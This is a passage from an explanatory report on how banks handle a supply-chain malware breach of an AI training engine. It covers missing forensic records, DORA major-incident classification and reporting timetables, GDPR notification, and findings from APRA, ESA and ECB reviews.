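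An older model may be less accurate, which can mean more work for staff. If the bank screens a million payments a day and the January version flags 0.15% of them instead of 0.10%, staff get 500 more alerts a day. At six minutes each, these take 50 hours, or about a day's work for seven people.

Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026) reports that APRA, Australia's supervisor of banks, insurers and pension funds, expects credible fallback processes where AI supports critical operations. A fallback that needs seven trained people is unlikely to meet this expectation if the bank doesn't have them. The yearly test of recovery plans that DORA requires is a good time to check whether it does. BaFin notes that these plans should include AI systems according to how critical they are, with set recovery times.

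#### If records are missing

| Missing record | Question the bank can't answer | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | Did data leave, and where did it go? | All data the jobs read has leaked |
| Jobs and their identities | Which datasets could the malware read? | All 12 |
| Provenance records | Which models did the bank train on the image? | Any of the 60 |
| Earlier copies of datasets | Did anyone change the training records? | Retraining may repeat the damage |
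| Independent list of model hashes | Did anyone replace a model file? | Every stored file is suspect |

These assumptions add a lot of work. If validation takes two working days per model, checking 9 retrained models takes 18 days and checking 60 takes 120. File dates are a poor substitute for provenance records, because copying a file can change its date and an intruder can set any date they like.

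A connection log, even a complete one, usually records the destination and the amount of data but not the contents of encrypted traffic. If a job sent 2 gigabytes to an approved storage service, the bank may not be able to tell whether the transfer included stolen records.

Logs may also be deleted before a breach is discovered. The xz backdoor went undiscovered for about five weeks, so a bank that keeps logs for 30 days would have no records from the first days of a similar breach. To test whether the records are good enough, a reviewer can pick a package version at random and give the platform team an hour to name every model trained with it.

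### Reporting deadlines

#### Whether the breach is a major incident

DORA requires financial entities to report major incidents to their supervisor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the test. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets either of these conditions:

- Someone has gained successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the entity's systems, and this access may result in data losses.
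- The incident passes at least two other thresholds. These include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000.

The invented breach meets the first condition, because the malicious package ran inside an engine that supports lending. Because the rule says "may", a bank would be wrong to wait for proof of theft before classifying the incident. The breach would probably meet the second condition too, since it lasted three days and the costs include staff time and outside investigators.

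It is less clear whether the same intrusion into an unimportant system would count as major. A recital describes access to systems that support critical or important functions as always major, but Article 6 treats any successful malicious access to the entity's systems as affecting critical services. A cautious bank would follow Article 6 because it is broader.

#### The timetable

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets deadlines for three reports on a major incident. The initial notification is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the entity becomes aware of it. The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of submitting the initial notification. The final report is due within one month of the intermediate report or its latest update.

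Suppose the bank classifies the breach as major at 14:00 on Thursday and sends the initial notification at 17:00.

| Time | Hours since the bank became aware | Step or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, 10:00 | 0 | The bank confirms that its image contains the package |
| Thursday, 14:00 | 4 | It classifies the incident as major |
| Thursday, 17:00 | 7 | It sends the initial notification |
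| Thursday, 18:00 | 8 | Deadline for the initial notification |
| Friday 5 February, 10:00 | 24 | Outer limit, if classification had come later on the first day |
| Sunday 7 February, 10:00 | 72 | Data-protection deadline, counted from the earliest possible moment |
| Sunday, 17:00 | 79 | Deadline for the intermediate report |
| Friday 12 February | About 8 days | Normal service returns, and the bank updates its report |
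| Friday 12 March | About 5 weeks | Deadline for the final report |

Banks get no extra time if the first two reports are due at a weekend, so they need staff available to file them. If the deadline for the final report falls on a weekend or bank holiday, the bank has until noon on the next working day.

A bank that classifies a breach just after the 24-hour limit has more time to notify the supervisor than one that classifies it just before. If the bank classified the breach at 09:00 on Friday, it would have only one hour, but if it did so at 11:00, after the 24 hours had passed, it would have four. A bank that classifies late should record its reasons, or the supervisor may suspect that it delayed to gain time. If it can't meet a deadline, it must tell the supervisor before that deadline passes and explain the delay.

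The initial notification covers what happened, how and when the bank discovered it, why the bank classified the incident as major, which countries are affected, and whether the bank has activated its business continuity plan. The intermediate report adds the affected systems, the temporary measures and, where applicable, the attacker's techniques. The root cause, costs and losses aren't required until the final report. BaFin also recommends labelling incidents that involve AI systems and agreeing with cloud providers how they will report their own incidents.

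#### The data-protection deadline

Reporting to the financial supervisor doesn't replace notification under the GDPR. The bank must notify its data-protection authority of a personal-data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the customers.

Under the EDPB's guidance, the notification period starts when the organisation is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The bank might argue that it reached this point only on Thursday evening, when it read the storage log. Planning to notify by 10:00 on Sunday is safer, and the bank can add details later. The loan records carry codes instead of names, so the risk assessment needs to consider whether the malware could also reach the key that links the codes to names.

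The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on data-protection and incident-reporting rules. That position would extend the deadline to 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The European Commission's original proposal also had a 96-hour limit, but only for "high risk" breaches, as Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains.

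The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that member states want each country to have its own entry point for reports instead of a single EU one. Negotiations were still awaiting the European Parliament's position, so the bank should keep to the 72-hour deadline.

### How well institutions apply the controls

The most relevant published review is by APRA, which in late 2025 examined how AI is used and governed across all the industries it regulates. The law firm Ashurst says the sample was a select group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees.

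In a letter of 30 April 2026, APRA reported that institutions' systems for managing accounts and permissions had not been adapted for AI agents, and that programmers using AI were producing code so fast that it strained the controls on changes and releases. APRA also found gaps in the scope and coverage of security testing, and raised concerns about how long institutions take to do work such as patching.

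A supervisor's examination is stronger evidence than a survey in which companies assess themselves. However, the review left out small institutions and covered AI in general rather than training engines, so it can't be used to estimate how many banks would fail the four tests.

In *APRA's AI letter*, the law firm Clayton Utz interprets the review to mean that institutions can't rely on one-off checks and traditional change management. It reads APRA's criticism as extending to institutions that applied existing frameworks to AI without rethinking the assumptions behind them. This position is more demanding than BaFin's view that DORA's requirements are sufficient.

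The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and markets in the EU, have counted incidents rather than tested controls. Their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) records 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per financial entity. Almost a third originated with third parties, and two-thirds caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. Only 10% were related to cybersecurity, according to Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA* (2026).

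The ESAs think this low share suggests that existing safeguards were generally effective. They may be right, but the figures include only incidents that somebody noticed. Most incidents qualified as major because of downtime or the number of clients and transactions affected. A copied model file or a poisoned dataset may cause no downtime, so it could easily go unreported.

The count also leaves out about 15% of the incidents notified, because their final reports had not arrived by 5 February 2026. Reporting practices still differ between countries and sectors, and the ESAs caution that the number of incidents is not in itself a measure of risk.

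Inspections may eventually provide better evidence. KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026* describes DORA inspections in countries including Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece as more demanding than earlier IT inspections. The European Central Bank's results for 2025 (ECB, 2025) mention legally binding measures against severe weaknesses that inspectors had found, but readers can seldom tell from such summaries whether a training engine was involved.

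The ECB has since put more pressure on the largest banks. In a letter of 7 July, described in A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), it told them to deal with open findings on technology and security without delay. The banks had to submit action plans by 31 October, and the ECB intends to compare these across banks. To free up staff for this work, it moved its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.
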